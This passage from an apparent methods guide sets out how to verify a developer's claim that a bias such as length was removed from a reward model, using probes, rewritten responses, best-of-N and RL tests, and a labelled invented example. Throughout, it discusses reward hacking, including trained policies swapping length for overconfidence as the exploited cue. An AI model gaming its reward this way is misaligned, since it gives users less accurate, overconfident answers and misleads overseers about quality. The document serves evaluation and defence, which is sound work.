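New probes are easy to train because they need only activations and labels for the cue. At a minimum, the verifier trains a linear probe and a small neural network, and tests each on 1,000 new examples, half with the cue. A probe performing at chance will usually score within 3 percentage points of 50%, so a score of 55% counts as a detection. The verifier then deletes or shifts what the probes found and measures how the reward changes. The same tests are run on the original reward model for comparison. A detection refutes the claim that the cue is no longer encoded. If the developer claimed only that the reward model doesn't use the cue, verification continues.

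The fourth check alters the cue in actual responses and scores both versions. Suppose the cue's effect varies between pairs by half a standard deviation of the reward. With 400 pairs, each made by rewriting twice, the verifier can measure the average effect to within 0.05 standard deviations. Because opposite effects can cancel in the average, the verifier should examine individual pairs and groups of prompts too. The test should include prompts where the cue deserves a reward, such as requests for a detailed answer. The verifier should also alter the other listed cues, because weakening one bias can strengthen another, as happened with OffsetBias. If adding the cue still changes the reward by more than the agreed margin, in either direction, the verifier returns the reward model to the developer.

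The fifth check measures the correlation between cue and reward among responses to the same prompt. It needs about 500 prompts, each with 16 responses from the policy that the developer plans to train. Lamparth and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the correlation pooled across prompts, to see how much of the dependence comes only from differences between prompts. A small correlation within prompts does not prove that the fix failed, since longer answers may be better. But if the fix has strengthened or clearly reversed the correlation, the developer should refit the fix on differences within prompts before anyone trains a policy.

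### Testing the policies

Best-of-N selection is the way to apply optimization pressure that takes the least compute, and the verifier can increase the pressure by raising N. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. The verifier needs only one pool of 64 responses per prompt for all three values of N, because the smaller samples can be drawn from it. The same pool works for every version of the reward model, since only the scores change.

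At each N, the verifier compares the responses that the original and debiased reward models select. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) that shows why both the trend and the comparison matter. With the reward model UltraRM, selected responses became more flattering as N rose to 32, and adding a penalty based on a flattery probe reversed this trend. With another reward model, flattery fell as N rose even without the penalty, so testing only the penalized version would have overstated the penalty's effect. The experiment did not measure response quality. The procedure stops at this step if quality falls by more than the margin, or if another cue shifts further with each increase in N and quality does not improve.

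A reward model that passes this check still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from a different starting point than the policy can do well in best-of-N selection but lag behind in PPO. The seventh check therefore uses at least two starting policies from different model families. Training two policies against both the original and the debiased reward model, with four random seeds for each combination, takes 16 short runs. A small laboratory can do this, since Lamparth and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in their GRPO runs and used one rented GPU at a time.

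A failure with either starting policy refutes the general claim that the cue is gone, though the claim may still hold for the other policy. If neither quality nor any listed cue changes, the verifier should report the KL divergence between the policies trained on the original and the debiased rewards. A value of zero means the fix had no effect on training.

The last thing to check is the standard of quality used for both kinds of policy test. Known answers are the best standard. For open-ended responses, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of stronger language models that took no part in training. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. However, the panel applied the same rubric as the training judge, so it could not detect faults in the rubric. Lamparth and colleagues report that, in the same study,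 judges without the rubric rated a trained policy higher than its starting point only on completeness, and lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. An independent standard therefore needs different criteria as well as a different judge.

A second judge is also useful during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. A judge that always scores answers too high by the same amount cannot cause or hide a growing gap. But a judge that favors confident answers inflates its scores more as the policy becomes more confident, and if both judges share this bias, the gap may never grow. When two independent standards disagree about whether quality rose or fell, the verifier should resolve the disagreement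 before giving a verdict.

### Three diagnostics

If a policy changes, the verifier needs to know whether the fix only rescaled the rewards. For example, reducing their standard deviation from 2.0 to 1.6 by rescaling has the same effect as raising β from 0.02 to 0.025. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread on a fixed set before and after the fix. The spread within prompts matters for the policy. The verifier should train once with the new rewards as they are and once with the original spread restored. If the training code already divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, the two runs will be nearly identical.

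A second diagnostic tests whether the removal was too strong or took out useful signal. Instead of subtracting the whole fitted term gᵢfᵢ, the verifier subtracts a fraction c of it,

r − c · gᵢfᵢ,

and repeats the policy test for several values of c between 0 and 1. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the full removal was too strong if some fraction gives higher true quality than the original reward, and that it took out useful signal if none does.

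They propose running this sweep at a fixed β, which can give the wrong answer when the spread also changes. The table shows what happens in the earlier example when the developer deletes only part of the length term.

| Share of length term removed | Quality, spread not restored | Quality, spread restored | Confidence, spread restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 1.15 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
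| 50% | 1.10 | 1.35 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.67 |

If the verifier does not restore the spread, quality falls steadily across the sweep, which suggests that the length term was useful. With the spread restored, every fraction improves on the original reward, and 75% is best. Confidence rises throughout, so the shift occurs at every fraction. In an actual experiment, each figure would be noisy, and the best of several noisy figures tends to be too high. The verifier should therefore rerun the best fraction with new seeds.

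The third diagnostic is to repeat the work with both human and model labels. Lamparth and colleagues advise building the fix twice, on audit sets from different kinds of annotators, and comparing the outcomes. Retraining methods depend directly on the labels, but a length correction fitted to finished scores doesn't use preference labels, so its two audit sets must also contain different responses. Quality judgments also need to be repeated with both kinds of annotators. Human labels can also differ between datasets. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison of two human preference datasets in which a rule favoring neutral answers over informative ones agreed with 58.0% of the relevant labels in one and 40.8% in the other.

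### From results to a verdict

| Fresh probes | Altered responses | Optimized policies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At chance | Reward stays the same | Quality holds and no other listed cue shifts | Erased within the tested class of probes |
| Detect the cue | Reward stays the same | Quality holds and no other listed cue shifts | Encoded but unused |
| Either result | Reward still changes, although the audit-set correlation is zero | Often show more of the cue | Hidden from the first test |
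| Either result | Reward stays the same | Another cue shifts and quality does not rise | Replaced by another cue |
| Either result | Reward stays the same, or adding the cue now lowers it | Quality falls and no other listed cue shifts | Overcorrected |
| Any result | Too uncertain to rule out a failure | Too uncertain to rule out a failure | Undecided |

If quality rises but another cue also shifts, the verifier should count the fix as a contaminated success and report both changes. The verdict on a reward model can also depend on the starting policy.

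### An invented report from start to verdict

In this invented example, a company announces that it has "eliminated length bias" by deleting a length direction from its reward model's last hidden state. On its audit set, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.41 to 0.02, and ranking accuracy stayed at 84%. The company also trained one policy on the old rewards and one on the new. The old-reward policy answered 56% of 1,000 factual questions correctly and the new-reward policy answered 54%, a difference the company calls insignificant.

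The 95% margin of error on the first figure is

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000) = 0.031,

or about 3 points either way. The difference between two such figures has a margin of about 4.4 points, so the results are compatible with anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 6. To measure the difference to within 2 points, the company would need about 4,800 questions for each policy. Asking both policies the same questions usually narrows the interval. More questions would not show how much the results vary from one training run to the next, though, and this can matter more, as it seems to have done in the GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

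The verifier takes "eliminated" to mean that padding no longer affects the reward and that policies no longer exploit length or a replacement cue. A drop of more than 3 points in accuracy, or a rise of more than 0.03 in average stated confidence, counts as failure. Other cues on the list include formatting, flattery and refusals. The verifier confirms that the company has not seen the test prompts, then examines the reward model.

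| Measurement | Old reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for length | 97% ± 1 | 51% ± 3 |
| Small neural network | 98% ± 1 | 78% ± 3 |
| Effect of padding, in standard deviations of the reward | +0.40 ± 0.05 | +0.02 ± 0.05 |
| Correlation with length within prompts | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of rewards within prompts | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The new reward model still encodes length in a nonlinear form, but padding no longer raises the reward on average or in any group of prompts. So far, length counts as "encoded but unused," and the company's edit has worked as intended.

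Best-of-N selection gives weak evidence of a problem. The new reward model selects answers that are no more confident than the old one's at N = 4, but 0.01 more confident at N = 16 and 0.02 at N = 64, each with a margin of error of 0.01. Accuracy at N = 64 is 1 point lower, with a margin of 3. Neither change clearly exceeds the limits, so the verifier goes on to reinforcement learning, multiplying the new rewards by 1.25 to restore their spread. Policy A is from the same model family as the reward model, and policy B is from another. The table shows the difference between training on the new rewards and on the old, with four runs of each.

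| Starting policy | Length | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −45 tokens ± 12 | −7 points ± 4 | +0.06 ± 0.02 |
| B | −38 tokens ± 12 | −1 point ± 4 | +0.01 ± 0.02 |

Under policy A, confidence has replaced length as the cue. Under policy B, confidence stayed within its limit, but accuracy could have fallen by as much as 5 points, so the verdict for B is "undecided." None of the other listed cues shifted under either policy.

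The verifier then runs the sweep on policy A. Removing 25%, 50% and 75% of the length direction changes accuracy by +1, −2 and −4 points (each ± 4). These results don't show that a weaker edit would help, but they are too noisy to rule it out. On open-ended prompts, a language model prefers the answers of the policy trained on the new rewards in 54% of comparisons (± 3), while people prefer them in only 44% (± 4). Results on the factual questions support the human judgments, and the language model may be biased toward confident answers.

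The company can say that padding no longer raises its reward model's scores. It should withdraw the word "eliminated" and report that policy A became less accurate and more confident.

### What to report, and what to keep when compute is short

Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to publish the change in quality and in every listed cue for each starting policy, without averaging over policies. They also ask for the spread of the rewards and the quality curve from any sweep. A report should state the significance level too, because a margin of one standard error corresponds to only about 68% confidence. It should also say whether multiple cues were removed jointly or one after another. Both approaches give the same result for linear corrections fitted once to the same reward, but the results can differ if the developer refits between steps or mixes methods.

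A team with little compute should keep the written claim, the cue list, the altered-response test and best-of-N selection on questions with known answers. It can use one pool of 64 responses per question for best-of-N, then reuse that pool to measure the within-prompt correlations and the spread of the rewards and to run a rough version of the sweep, since these only require new scores. It can skip probes unless the claim is about encoding, and it can skip reinforcement learning if it limits the claim to best-of-64 selection from the policy it tested. Using fewer seeds is a worse way to save compute, because with a single pair of training runs the team can't distinguish an effect of the fix from ordinary variation between runs.

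Even the full procedure covers only the cues on the list. The strongest conclusion Lamparth and colleagues would allow is "no substitution within the measured panel." If an unlisted cue shifts, the verifier will notice only if measured quality also falls, and then the result will look like overcorrection. A longer list makes a missed shift less likely but can't rule it out. Few verifiers would have listed triple spaces between words as a cue before an automated search found that bias.
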